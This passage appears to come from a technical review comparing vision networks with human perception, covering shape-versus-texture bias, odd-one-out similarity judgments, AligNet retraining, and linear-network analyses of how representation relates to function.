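The two measures rise together, though at different rates, so a shape-biased network does make more human-like errors. Going from the network with 21.4% shape bias to the one with 81.4% closes about 80% of the gap to people's shape bias, but about 48% of the gap to the kappa of 0.331 between two people.

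Some of the remaining gap in kappa could come from accuracy. The study's table of accuracies omits the stylized network, so we can't calculate the network's highest possible kappa exactly. If it named the shape on 60% of the images, against people's 77.5%, its kappa could have reached about 0.61, and accuracy alone would not explain the measured 0.195. On that assumption, the network usually prefers shape, as people do, but often fails to recognize the shape on different images than people do.

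### Criticisms of the images and the response screen

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that several features of the original experiment pushed networks towards texture and people towards shape.

Style transfer copies color along with surface pattern, and it can also copy contours and pieces of outlines, so the texture cues in these images aren't pure texture. An image that combines a boat's shape with a chair's texture has recognizable parts of chairs scattered across it, and a network that answers "chair" may be responding to those parts. The original paper's definition of texture partly allows for this, since it counts a picture of many bottles side by side as a bottle texture, even though each bottle has its own shape.

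Kim and colleagues tested how pure the shape and texture cues in cue-conflict images are by comparing how well networks recognized each category from different kinds of image. If the shape cue conveys an object's whole form, the categories that are easy to recognize from it should also be easy to recognize from silhouettes and edge drawings. Across categories, performance on the shape cue correlated with performance on edge drawings but not on silhouettes. Performance on the texture cue also correlated with performance on the pure shape images, which suggests that the texture cue contained some shape information. The evidence is suggestive at best, because there are only 16 categories and some may be easier than others whatever the cue.

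Another complaint is that style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. CNNs add up local evidence across positions, so the texture category gets more evidence. Burgert and colleagues cite an airplane shape surrounded by clock texture.

People saw the same backgrounds and still chose the shape, but they may have had trouble recognizing the textures. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to name either the shape or the texture category in cue-conflict images. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two people and corrects for chance, was 0.73 for shape and only 0.29 for texture. People had little difficulty with the original texture photographs in 2018, so the problem seems to arise when style transfer combines them with objects. Style transfer matches textures using a network's features, so it may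 preserve what a network needs to recognize an elephant's skin better than what a person needs. If so, the 95.9% figure partly reflects people's difficulty identifying the textures, not just their preference for shape.

Burgert and colleagues also object that the icons on the response screen showed each category by its outline, which could have prompted an unsure participant to look for a matching shape. This criticism applies only to the human score, since the networks had no screen. The icons would have to account for 53 percentage points to bring people down to AlexNet's level. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues told ten people to go by texture and another ten to go by shape. The median response time was 942 milliseconds in the texture group, 827 in the shape group, and 828 among people given neutral instructions. This fits the idea that people go by shape unless told otherwise,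 although both control groups used the same icons.

Kim and colleagues' final objection is that the test allows only 16 answers, although the networks learned 1,000, so a network whose first choice is "rabbit" may count as having answered "cat". When restricted to the test's categories, ImageNet-trained networks named the shape on an average of 20% of the images and the texture on 30%. With all labels available, they named the shape on 4% and the texture on 21%. Calculated from these averages, the shape bias, or the share of shape answers among all shape and texture answers, is 40% with restricted labels and 16% with the full set. The restriction therefore distorts the result by making networks look less biased towards texture.

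### Tests without conflicting cues

Burgert and colleagues avoided conflicting cues by weakening one kind of feature at a time in ordinary photographs and measuring how much accuracy remained. They used 800 photographs in the same 16 categories, most of them chosen because a ResNet-50 classified them with high confidence. To disrupt global shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid disrupted local shape as well. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed color by converting the photographs to grayscale. Twenty people classified the images by clicking on written category names instead of icons.

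The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. The second ResNet-50 has the same design as the first but was trained with a more modern procedure.

| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
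| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy when the filter reduced texture but lost most of it when the 6 × 6 shuffle disrupted local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that standard CNNs depend mainly on local shape, and that the cue-conflict results may reflect this. CLIP was closest to people on every alteration.

However, the alterations were not equally strong. In the researchers' own check, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the measured texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the measured shape. A network that depended equally on texture and shape would therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffle.

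Shuffling also adds a grid of false edges. Burgert and colleagues measured their effect by drawing the grid lines from a shuffled photograph onto the intact one. With an 8 × 8 grid, the lines alone reduced ResNet-50 to 54% of its original accuracy, and full shuffling reduced it to 7%, so the lines produced about half of the total loss. The researchers point out that the lines also interrupt some real contours, and that full shuffling did much more damage, so false edges can't be the whole explanation.

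Kim and colleagues also avoided conflicting cues by building a new set of 6,000 images that each contain only shape or only texture. Ten categories have a distinctive shape (such as clock and hourglass) and ten have a distinctive texture (such as strawberry and brain coral). A network ranks all its labels for each image, and the image's score is 1 divided by the rank of the correct label, so it scores 1 if the correct label comes first and 1/2 if it comes second. The network's shape sensitivity is its average score on the shape images, and its texture sensitivity is its average score on the texture images. Reporting both avoids the problem with the ratio.

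Kim and colleagues also calculate a preference from the two sensitivities. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on the new images, which is almost neutral, compared with 0.77 on cue-conflict images. But shape and texture never compete in the new images, and the two kinds of cue come from different categories. The 0.49 means that ResNet-50 ranks the correct label about as highly for a clock's shape as for a strawberry's surface. We can't infer from it which cue would decide the answer if an image contained both.

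### What a defender of the original finding can still claim

When an image combines the shape of one object with the stylized texture of another, ImageNet-trained CNNs usually classify it by texture, while people usually classify it by shape. Hermann and colleagues found the same texture preference in networks they trained themselves.

This result isn't inevitable with these images. After stylized training, the same ResNet-50 design chose the shape 81% of the time on them, despite their textured backgrounds and leaked contours. The decoding results show that shape information from these images reaches the late layers of texture-biased networks. A critic can still argue that a fair test would have given less extreme scores, and results from the new image set partly support this.

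A defender can also use the suppression results. When texture was reduced, ResNet-50 lost 20% of its accuracy and people lost 2%. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, where the network has to tell one dog breed from another, it lost about 38% on average with the same kind of filter. So even by the critics' test, standard CNNs depend on texture more than people do. They also depend much more on local shape, which the original experiment could not detect.

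Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Geirhos and colleagues contrasted local texture with global shape, and small recognizable parts fit neither category well. A network that recognizes a cat from an ear and a patch of fur, wherever they appear, is texture-biased under the 2018 account but relies on local shape under the 2025 account. Both accounts predict that the network will often miss the overall outline in a new cue-conflict image.

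The stronger claim, that all CNNs must prefer texture, has not held up. Changes in training data and augmentation alone raised the share of images ResNet-50 classified by shape from about 20% to over 60% or 80%, depending on the change. The 2018 paper also attributed the bias to ImageNet, so its position on this point is closer to its critics' than the opposing titles suggest.

### Vision-language and generative models

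Researchers often report a human-like shape bias in models trained on text and images together, or trained to generate images, but the measured strength of the bias depends on the test. Kim and colleagues examined three versions of OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP trained on about two billion image-text pairs, and three of DINOv2, trained on 142 million images without text. They froze each model and fitted a linear classifier to ImageNet labels. Only one of the three OpenCLIP versions differed significantly from a neutral 50% on cue-conflict images, but all six models significantly preferred shape on the new images.

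These scores also depend on the readout. CLIP can classify an image by matching it to written category names, but here the answers came from a classifier fitted to ImageNet photographs, in which shape and texture go together. Hermann and colleagues decoded a lot of shape information from networks whose answers followed texture, so a score from one readout may not describe the whole model.

Generative models and ordinary classifiers are also hard to compare because they usually differ in size, design and training data as well as in what they learn to do. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work by Wolff and colleagues in which blurring the input to an ordinary classifier partly reproduced the shape bias of generative models. To isolate the effect of the training goal, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues trained versions of one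 network design that differed only in the balance between two goals: the discriminative goal of labeling each image correctly and the generative goal of learning which images are probable.

One network can do both. For an image x, it produces a score f(x, y) for every category y. The probability of a category given the image is:

p(y | x) = exp f(x, y) / (sum of exp f(x, y′) over all categories y′)

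This is how an ordinary classifier turns scores into probabilities. The sum in the denominator also serves as a measure of how probable the image itself is, up to a constant. Adding the same amount to all of an image's scores doesn't change the classifier's answers, so ordinary training leaves the overall level of the scores free for the generative goal to use. A mixing value α sets the balance between the two goals, from 0 (discriminative only) to 1 (generative only).

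Chang Ortega and colleagues trained eleven networks across this range and compared them with people on six benchmarks, including shape bias on cue-conflict images and error consistency on altered photographs. On every benchmark, the most human-like network was a mixture, often with α near 0.5. They also adjusted test images step by step to raise the probability the network assigned to them, which produced more shape answers without retraining.

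Neither extreme was best on any of the six benchmarks, but this is weaker evidence for mixtures than it seems. Nine of the eleven networks are mixtures, so if the best network on each benchmark were picked at random, mixtures would still be best on all six about 30% of the time. The network at α = 1 is also trained without labels, so we would expect it to do poorly on any naming task. It is more persuasive that the best networks cluster around the middle of the range, and the training goal is the likely cause because design and data stayed fixed.

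The study measured shape bias and error consistency on different images. Mixed training improved both, but we don't know whether networks trained this way choose shape over texture on the same cue-conflict images as people do.

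## Odd-one-out judgments about everyday objects

Cue-conflict images test only shape and texture, but people also compare objects in many other ways, such as by what they are made of or what they are for. To study these comparisons, Hebart and colleagues built THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of everyday object, and used it for an odd-one-out task. Each participant sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. Participants don't have to name the objects, and no answer counts as correct.

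In some of these triplets, such as a cat, a dog and a candelabra, the choice is obvious, but in others, such as a knife, a table and a candelabra, it isn't (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022, *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*). Someone could pair the knife with the candelabra because both are metal, or the knife with the table because people use both at meals.

The 1,854 objects form about 1.06 billion possible triplets. The 2022 study used 1.46 million answers from 5,301 people, so almost all triplets had no answer, and those that did usually had just one. To measure how much people agree, Hebart and colleagues also collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets. They estimated that a perfect model of the average person could match at most 67.2% of individual answers. Guessing matches 33.3%, so a model that matches 50% is about halfway between chance and the maximum.

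### Reading a choice from a representation

A network that labels photographs has no built-in way to pick an odd one out, so researchers have to supply a readout. Muttenthaler and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between each pair of the network's representations of the three photographs, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and lower when they diverge. They then took the object outside the most similar pair as the odd one out. They call the resulting accuracy zero-shot because the procedure isn't fitted to human answers.

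Networks that were better at classifying ImageNet photographs were hardly any better at this task (a correlation of 0.099). Networks of different designs scored about the same if they were trained with the same objective, the quantity that training tries to optimize. The number of adjustable connections made no visible difference. But ResNet-50 networks trained with different objectives had substantially different scores.

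ImageNet accuracy only weakly predicted how well models matched people's odd-one-out choices. It predicted odd-one-out accuracy well when the researchers took the correct answers from a standard grouping of categories instead, so the weak link with human choices is not a general fault of the task.

Networks trained on image-text pairs, or on a private Google collection of about three billion labeled images, also generally matched people better than networks trained on ImageNet. Before any fitting, this advantage depended on the kind of object. Image-text networks did well on triplets in which people had grouped animals together, but they were among the worst on triplets about vehicles.

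### What a linear transformation changes

A network may contain the properties that people use but give them the wrong weight. To test this, Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a linear transformation, a square table of numbers W that turns each representation x into a new one:

x′ = Wx

The similarity S of two objects is now the dot product of their new representations, which means multiplying the two activity patterns unit by unit and adding up the products. For three objects i, j and k, the model's probability of pairing i with j is:

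p(i with j) = exp S(i, j) / [exp S(i, j) + exp S(i, k) + exp S(j, k)]

Fitting adjusts W to make people's recorded answers as probable as possible, with a penalty on large entries in W. The network itself does not change.

In effect, W stretches some directions of the space and shrinks others. If W multiplies the size coordinate by 3 in the earlier square of large and small, red and blue objects, the distance between a large red and a small red object grows from 2 to 6. A large red and a large blue object are still 2 apart, so size now dominates the similarities.

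The observer who judges by size and the observer who judges by color each give the same four answers as before. More generally, as long as W doesn't shrink any direction to zero, a linear classifier using the new representation can make any decision that one using the old representation could. W also can't add information, because two photographs with identical representations before the transformation still have identical representations after it. A transformation can therefore make a model's geometry much more human-like without changing any category the model assigns.

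The fit improved the networks' similarity judgments, including those for photographs the researchers had left out of the fitting. The image-text networks and the one trained on three billion images now matched 60% to 61.5% of human answers. The image-text networks scored about the same whether they had trained on 400 million images or 6.6 billion, so the researchers doubted that more data alone would close the remaining gap.

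Without refitting, the same transformations also substantially improved the models' agreement, measured by RSA, with two other sets of human judgments. For one set, 20 people arranged 118 photographs on a screen so that similar ones lay close together. For the other, another 20 people did the same with 144 photographs. W therefore captured something about human similarity that wasn't specific to the odd-one-out task, although all three datasets consist of natural photographs.

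### People and VGG-16 choose on different dimensions

An accuracy score doesn't show which properties a choice depends on. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) directly compares these properties for people and VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet.

The researchers used VICE, a method that infers a list of dimensions from odd-one-out answers. VICE gives each object a weight on each dimension, and the similarity of two objects is the dot product of their weights. No weight can be negative, and most are zero, which makes the dimensions easier to interpret. VICE produced 68 dimensions from 4.7 million human answers, and 70 from 20 million answers that the researchers generated using the penultimate layer of the network VGG-16.

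The similarity tables of people and VGG-16 had a correlation of 0.55. By itself, this suggests that VGG-16 is a moderately good model of human similarity. Capturing 95% of the match took 40 of the network's dimensions, so it didn't come from just a handful of shared dimensions.

The dimensions looked less alike. Two experts, who didn't know which system each dimension came from, rated them as visual (such as "round" or "green"), semantic (such as "related to food"), mixed or unclear. Most of the human dimensions were semantic, while VGG-16 had many more visual and mixed ones. Even dimensions that seemed to match differed. One of the network's dimensions resembled the human dimension for animals, but some animals had very low weights on it, and cages and mesh had high ones.

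An invented example shows how such differences affect choices. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, report that a standard image classifier represented lizards close to some plants and fruits because of their similar texture, color or background. Suppose that people and a network both have an "animal" and a "green" dimension, with these weights:

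| Object | People: animal | People: green | Network: animal | Network: green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Rabbit | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cucumber | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 2 |

For people, the lizard and the rabbit have a similarity of 2 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 4. The lizard and the cucumber have 0.75, and the rabbit and the cucumber have 0. The formula above gives a 95% probability that people pick the cucumber as the odd one out. For the network, the lizard and the rabbit have a similarity of 0.5, while the lizard and the cucumber have 3, so it picks the rabbit with 88% probability.

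We can now replace the rabbit with a frog that has the same weights as the lizard, and the cucumber with a red brick that has zero weight on both dimensions. People and the network both pick the brick, with probabilities of 97% and 86%. Deleting one dimension at a time shows why. Without "animal", the human probability falls from 97% to 39%, but without "green" it barely changes. For the network, deleting "green" lowers the probability from 86% to 39%, and deleting "animal" lowers it only to 83%. People pick the brick because the lizard and the frog are animals, whereas the network picks it because they are green. If the brick were as green as the cucumber, people would still pick it, but the network would pair it with one of the animals.

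Mahner and colleagues ran this kind of deletion on 10 million triplets. The dimension that mattered most was usually semantic for people and more often visual or mixed for VGG-16. In a sizable fraction of triplets, people and VGG-16 made the same choice based on very different dimensions.

One limit of the study is that VICE infers the human dimensions from people's choices, so they model behavior and not brain activity. Another is that the researchers supplied the readout that produces the network's choices, and it weights every unit in the layer equally. VGG-16's own classifier weights the units differently for each category, so the network's labels for photographs might depend less on visual dimensions than its odd-one-out choices do.

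### AligNet: changing the geometry of a network

If behavior follows from geometry, a network with a more human-like geometry should also behave more like people. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested this with AligNet, a method for retraining existing vision networks on simulated human judgments. The 4.7 million answers in THINGS cover only 1,854 photographs, so they first built a model that could simulate human answers for any photograph.

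This model, the teacher, is a large image-text network with a linear transformation fitted to THINGS. In the 2022 study, the transformation was fitted only to predict which object a person picked, but here it was also fitted to reproduce how uncertain people were. Because most triplets have only one recorded answer, the researchers used VICE to estimate the probability of each of the three answers, then fitted the transformation to those probabilities. A penalty kept the transformation close to a uniform scaling, which preserves the network's fine distinctions between similar objects. The teacher matched 61.7% of human answers in the test data.

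The researchers then used the teacher to generate new data. They ran it on the roughly 1.3 million training photographs in ImageNet and sorted the photographs into 500 clusters according to their transformed representations. From these they drew 10 million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another. For every triplet, they recorded the teacher's similarity score for each of the three pairs, without collecting any human judgments.

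Finally, the researchers retrained several other networks, the students, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. Retraining changes a student's connections, so AligNet, unlike W, can alter what a network computes from a photograph. Another penalty discouraged large changes from the connections' original values.

### Effects at different levels of abstraction

All the students matched human answers in THINGS better than before, with relative gains of 21% to 74%. Because the teacher had learned from THINGS, the researchers collected new judgments for a stronger test. The resulting dataset, Levels, has three kinds of triplet. Coarse triplets show objects from broadly different categories, fine triplets show objects from within one category, and class-boundary triplets test whether an observer notices that one object belongs to a different class. The 2024 preprint by Muttenthaler, Greff and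 colleagues reports 473 participants.

| Kind of triplet | Networks before AligNet | Networks after AligNet | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Fine | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Class boundary | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

Accuracy improved most on the coarse triplets. One standard classifier had scored 36.1% on them, barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing. It did well at class boundaries, so it had learned which photographs belong to the same class, but it had learned very little about how people group the classes. On fine triplets, the best network scored 62.9% both before and after. At class boundaries, the strongest classifier had almost no room to improve, and the paper's figures conflict on whether it gained or lost half a point.

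The human level is how often one participant matched the majority of the others. A network can score above that level by matching the majority more often than a typical person does, so the higher scores don't mean that the networks understand similarity better than people do.

AligNet also brought the networks' uncertainty closer to people's. The researchers measured a network's uncertainty by how evenly it spread its probabilities over the three answers, and used response time as a stand-in for human uncertainty. On coarse triplets, the rank correlation between the two was at most 0.18 before AligNet and about 0.5 afterwards, so the retrained networks tended to be more uncertain about the triplets that people took longer to answer. A score based only on the majority answer would not show this.

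The teacher is a large, capable network, so the students might have gained from its general knowledge rather than from the human judgments. The researchers therefore asked people to judge cases where an AligNet network disagreed with an unaligned baseline. Every participant agreed more often with the AligNet network. This supports the claim that the human data changed the networks' similarity judgments, but it doesn't show what caused their gains on other tasks.

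### Does more human-like geometry improve classification?

Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested whether the retrained networks were better at ordinary classification. In the hardest test, a new classifier had to learn each category from a single labeled photograph. AligNet improved accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons across ten image collections. On a collection of pet photographs, DINOv2's accuracy rose 2.7-fold.

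We expect geometry to matter most when examples are scarce. A linear classifier trained on thousands of labeled photographs can learn to ignore irrelevant directions, even when the distances along them are large. But if its only example of an animal is one photograph of a lizard, it has almost no information except which other photographs lie nearby.

AligNet also helped when the training and test photographs came from different subgroups of the same categories. It raised accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that networks tend to misclassify.

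These tests compare a network's answers with correct labels, not people's answers, so they show that the new geometry is useful but not that it makes the network's errors more human-like. The best evidence that AligNet makes behavior more human-like still comes from similarity judgments, the kind of behavior it was designed to change.

### Learning new categories and rewards from images

*Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a network's representations predict the choices people make while learning something new. In one experiment, 91 people saw 120 photographs from THINGS, one at a time, and had to deliver each object to one of two dinosaurs with different tastes in gifts. The rule depended on a single dimension derived from odd-one-out judgments, namely how metallic, how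 food-related or how animal-related the object was. Objects in the upper half of that dimension went to one dinosaur and the rest to the other. Participants weren't told the rule, but after each choice they found out whether it was correct.

In the other experiment, 82 people chose between two photographs on each of 60 trials and then saw the reward for both. The reward increased with the object's value on one of the same three dimensions. No photograph appeared twice in either experiment, so participants had to generalize from the first trials onward.

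The researchers tested the representations of 86 networks on the same task. Before each trial, they trained a linear model on the photographs and feedback the participant had already seen and used it to predict the category or reward for the new photographs. They then used a small regression to estimate the participant's choice from these predictions. The score was 0 if these estimates were no better than random guessing and rose as they improved.

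All but one of the 86 sets of representations predicted people's choices better than chance. Versions of CLIP, the image-text network that also made the most human-like errors in the 2021 comparison, took the top seven places in category learning and the top six in reward learning. Some of them predicted people's choices better than the dimensions the researchers used to create the task. People don't know the rule at the start and make mistakes as they learn it, so the features that define the correct answers may not be the best predictors of people's answers.

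Larger networks also predicted choices better (a correlation of 0.48), whereas size made no difference in the 2022 odd-one-out study. Demircan and colleagues suspect that the learning tasks demand more of a representation.

The results give mixed support to the idea that a more human-like geometry predicts more human-like learning. Across all the networks, those with representations more similar to the human-derived dimensions predicted people's choices better (a correlation of 0.67), but the networks also differed in many other ways. A more controlled comparison used networks trained on the same dataset with either CLIP's objective or SimCLR's, which uses only images. The CLIP versions predicted people's choices better, even though the SimCLR versions had representations closer to the human-derived dimensions.

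The researchers also tested networks that others had made more human-like using three methods. gLocal, a forerunner of AligNet, uses the THINGS judgments. DreamSim uses human similarity judgments of synthetic images, and Harmonization trains networks to rely on the same parts of an image as people do. None of the three consistently improved predictions of people's choices, and DreamSim made them worse. The researchers did not test AligNet itself.

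Networks with higher odd-one-out accuracy still tended to score higher in the learning tasks, with a correlation of 0.54 before fitting a transformation and 0.61 after. That is a modest relationship, given that the tasks use the same photographs and the learning rules come from odd-one-out judgments.

### The best-fitting model may be the wrong one

Researchers often fit several networks to human answers and treat the one that then predicts human answers best as the best model of how people represent objects. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) tested whether this inference works when the correct model is known.

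For each of 20 vision networks, researchers fitted a full linear transformation to 4.5 million human answers from THINGS. Several networks came close to the human ceiling, and none was significantly better than all the others. The researchers then used one of the fitted networks to simulate human participants' answers, adjusting its randomness so that its answers varied about as much as people's do.

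The researchers then tested whether the method could identify which network had generated the simulated answers. They went back to the original representations of all 20 networks, including the generator, and fitted a new transformation for each network to the simulated data. If the method works, the generator should predict held-out answers best. They repeated this with each network as the generator and 30 different samples of triplets, for a total of 600 simulations for each amount of data.

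With a few thousand triplets for fitting, the method identified the right network less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% for a random pick. With 100,000 triplets, which is more than most experiments collect, it was right less than half the time. Even with 4.2 million triplets, it was right less than 80% of the time, and this fell to about 70% when the researchers added ten more networks.

Another network can predict the generator's answers better than the generator itself, because the transformation that produced those answers isn't reused when the generator is tested. The generator has to learn a new one from a limited number of noisy choices, and the fitting penalizes transformations that depart far from a uniform scaling. A network whose original geometry is already close to the human one needs a smaller correction, so it can fit the choices well more easily.

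The pattern of mistakes is consistent with this explanation. Fitting moved the geometry of all 20 networks towards the human one. Networks whose geometry moved a long way were harder to identify as the source of their own data. One version of CLIP, which started out fairly close to the human geometry, was often wrongly identified as the source of another network's answers. Networks whose fitted representations spread over many dimensions were also harder to identify.

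Differences in the number of values in W don't seem to fully explain the problem, which remained when Avitan and Golan reduced every network to 500 dimensions. Without that reduction, networks with larger layers have more values to adjust. VGG-16's penultimate layer, for example, has 4,096 units and needs a table of nearly 17 million values. Even on the easier question of which type of training objective a network had, the method was right only 73.7% of the time with the larger set of networks.

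Limiting the transformation made the networks easier to tell apart but worse at predicting human answers. Researchers who want the most accurate predictions should therefore use a flexible fit, while those who want to know which network is most like people should use a more restricted fit or none.

### What fitted agreement can still support

A high score after fitting shows that a linear transformation of a network's representations can reproduce many human choices. If the test uses new photographs, as it did in these studies, the score is also good evidence that the fitted model will predict people's answers to similar triplets. It is much weaker evidence that the original network organizes objects as people do, because the fitting may have supplied much of that organization.

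This affects some of the 2022 results more than others. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that design and size mattered little even before fitting, so that conclusion doesn't depend on the transformation. But fitting reduced the differences between networks with different training objectives, and the best networks were within 1.5 percentage points of one another afterward, so we shouldn't give their order much weight.

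AligNet's training also made its students' representations much more alike. This is a success, because the aim was to give every student the same human-like structure. But it also means we can't use a student's agreement with people to judge how human-like its original training had made it.

The problem is less of a concern in the learning experiments. Their linear models learned from the feedback in the task, and only a small regression was fitted to people's choices, so the fitting could add less human structure to a network's representations. But nobody has yet shown by simulation that this method would identify the right network, and each participant made at most 120 choices.

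The problem is probably worse with real people than in the simulations, because the true model of human similarity is unlikely to be among the 20 candidates. Avitan and Golan suggest testing networks on images unlike those used for fitting, and choosing images on which the fitted networks disagree. In the invented example, a single triplet with a green brick would distinguish an observer who groups animals together from one who groups by color, which no number of triplets like the lizard, the frog and the red brick could do.

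## Small networks in which function and representation are both known

Avitan and Golan could tell when their method picked the wrong network because they had generated the answers themselves. Other researchers have studied networks simple enough that they know both what the network computes and how its hidden layer represents each input. They can deliberately make networks that match in hidden-layer geometry but not in answers, or the reverse, and trace the cause.

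### Changing a hidden layer without changing the output

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyze linear networks with two layers of weights. The first table of weights, W₁, turns an input x into hidden activity h. The second, W₂, is the readout that turns the hidden activity into an output y:

h = W₁x

y = W₂h = W₂W₁x

The output therefore depends only on the product W₂W₁. Let Q be any square table of numbers with an inverse, Q⁻¹, which undoes it. If we replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, the new product is W₂Q⁻¹QW₁, which equals W₂W₁. The hidden activity changes from h to Qh, but the output stays the same for every input.

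Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden units and one output. The first layer copies the inputs, and the readout adds the hidden units, so its weights are 1 and 1. The matrix Q, with rows (1, 0) and (2, 1), leaves the first hidden unit unchanged and adds twice its activity to the second. The inverse of Q has rows (1, 0) and (−2, 1), so the new readout weights are −1 and 1.

| Item | Original hidden activity | New hidden activity | Output of both networks |
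|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (1, 3) | 2 |
| B | (2, 1) | (2, 5) | 3 |
| C | (1, 3) | (1, 5) | 4 |

In the original network, A and B are closest (a distance of 1), followed by A and C (2), then B and C (2.24). In the new one, B and C are closest (1), followed by A and C (2), then A and B (2.24). The order is reversed, so the rank correlation between the two distance tables is −1. If one network were a person and the other a model, no behavioral test could tell them apart, even one with unfamiliar or borderline items.

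Linear prediction, unlike RSA, would give these two networks a perfect score, because multiplying one hidden layer by Q produces the other.

Changing the function while keeping the geometry takes only a new readout, as in the earlier four-item example.

### Which hidden representations a task allows

Many pairs of weight tables fit the same training data equally well. Braun and colleagues describe four overlapping classes of these solutions, which differ in what they require beyond the lowest possible training error. "Size" in the table means the sum of the squared entries.

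| Class | Further requirement | Distances in the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| General linear solutions | None | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares solutions | Smallest product W₂W₁ | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm solutions | Smallest total size of hidden activity and readout weights | Fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight-norm solutions | Smallest total size of W₁ and W₂ | Fixed by the training data |

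To show how much freedom the first two classes leave, Braun and colleagues used a task in which a network learns where items belong in a hierarchy. They found a solution whose hidden representations form the shape of an elephant. The network solves the task perfectly, but the similarities between its representations are unrelated to the hierarchy. Braun and colleagues call such representations task-agnostic.

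In the last two classes, the hidden representation can still rotate or flip without changing the distances between items. Braun and colleagues call these representations task-specific. On the hierarchy task, the minimum representation-norm solution gave items more similar representations the closer they were in the hierarchy. The minimum weight-norm solution combined the hierarchy with similarities among the raw inputs.

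Braun and colleagues simulated networks that drift at random from one solution to another. When a comparison involved a least-squares solution, the RSA correlation rose and fell unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. The correlation stayed constant between task-specific solutions, but a minimum representation-norm network and a minimum weight-norm network that computed the same function still did not match perfectly. Linear prediction was little better at identifying networks with the same function, since its scores depended more on the class of solution.

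RSA can therefore be a good guide to function in these networks, but only if something has pushed both networks towards the same kind of solution.

### Why noise in the weights narrows the choice

One thing that could push them there is noise in the weights themselves, such as fluctuations in the strength of a brain's synapses. Suppose every weight shifts by a small random amount. A shift in the first layer disturbs a hidden unit, and the readout multiplies that disturbance by the unit's outgoing weight, so large readout weights make the error worse. A shift in a readout weight causes an error in proportion to the hidden activity it multiplies, so large activity makes the error worse too. If the noise in each layer is scaled suitably, the expected error, apart from a constant, is proportional to:

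(sum of squared hidden activity over the training items) + (sum of squared readout weights)

The minimum representation-norm solutions are the ones that make this sum as small as possible.

In the example, the sum is 17 + 2 = 19 for the original network and 65 + 2 = 67 for the altered one. The lowest possible value is about 10.8, which a network reaches when its hidden layer encodes only the answer. It places A, B and C along a line at 0.86, 1.29 and 1.72, then multiplies each position by a readout weight of 2.32 to get 2, 3 and 4. Every network that reaches the minimum has the same distances between A, B and C, with B halfway between A and C because its output is halfway between theirs.

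Input noise, by contrast, causes extra error that depends only on W₂W₁, which Q leaves unchanged. Accuracy on new data also depends only on W₂W₁, so a linear network can generalize well and tolerate noisy inputs with almost any hidden geometry.

This suggests one reason why separately trained networks, and perhaps brains, often have similar representations. Training methods that favor small weights would also favor task-specific solutions. Braun and colleagues describe this as a tendency of some systems, not a general law, and their analysis doesn't establish that brains are under the same pressure.

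They also tested a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units that classifies handwritten digits. Training from small initial weights gave it a task-specific representation. They then adjusted the weights until the hidden activity for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while keeping every predicted label in the training set the same. This adjustment guarantees less than Q does, because the labels of images outside the training set could change.

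Other adjustments preserved the nonlinear network's output exactly. For example, adding hidden units that the readout ignores changed the distances between hidden representations. It also made the network more sensitive to noise in its weights, as we'd expect from the linear case.

### Features learned equally well and represented unequally

These constructions show that function and representation can separate, but not that they commonly do, because networks are not normally trained to draw elephants. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) reports a milder separation in networks trained in the ordinary way.

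In the basic experiment, a four-layer network receives 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, and is trained to output two features. The easy feature is the value of one particular input. The hard one is whether the sum of four other inputs is odd. The features are statistically independent, and each has its own output, so neither matters more for the task. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately and the hard one much later, but by the end of training it computed both perfectly on new inputs.

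In *Representation biases* (2025), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer they could predict from each feature's value. The easy feature predicted over 50% of the variation, and the hard one only around 5%. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard one.

The hard feature affected the output even though it accounted for only a small share of the variance. When the researchers shifted the hidden activity along the direction associated with the hard feature, they could flip the network's answers about that feature without changing its answers about the easy one. The hard feature needed a smaller shift than the easy one because the two groups of inputs lay closer together along its direction.

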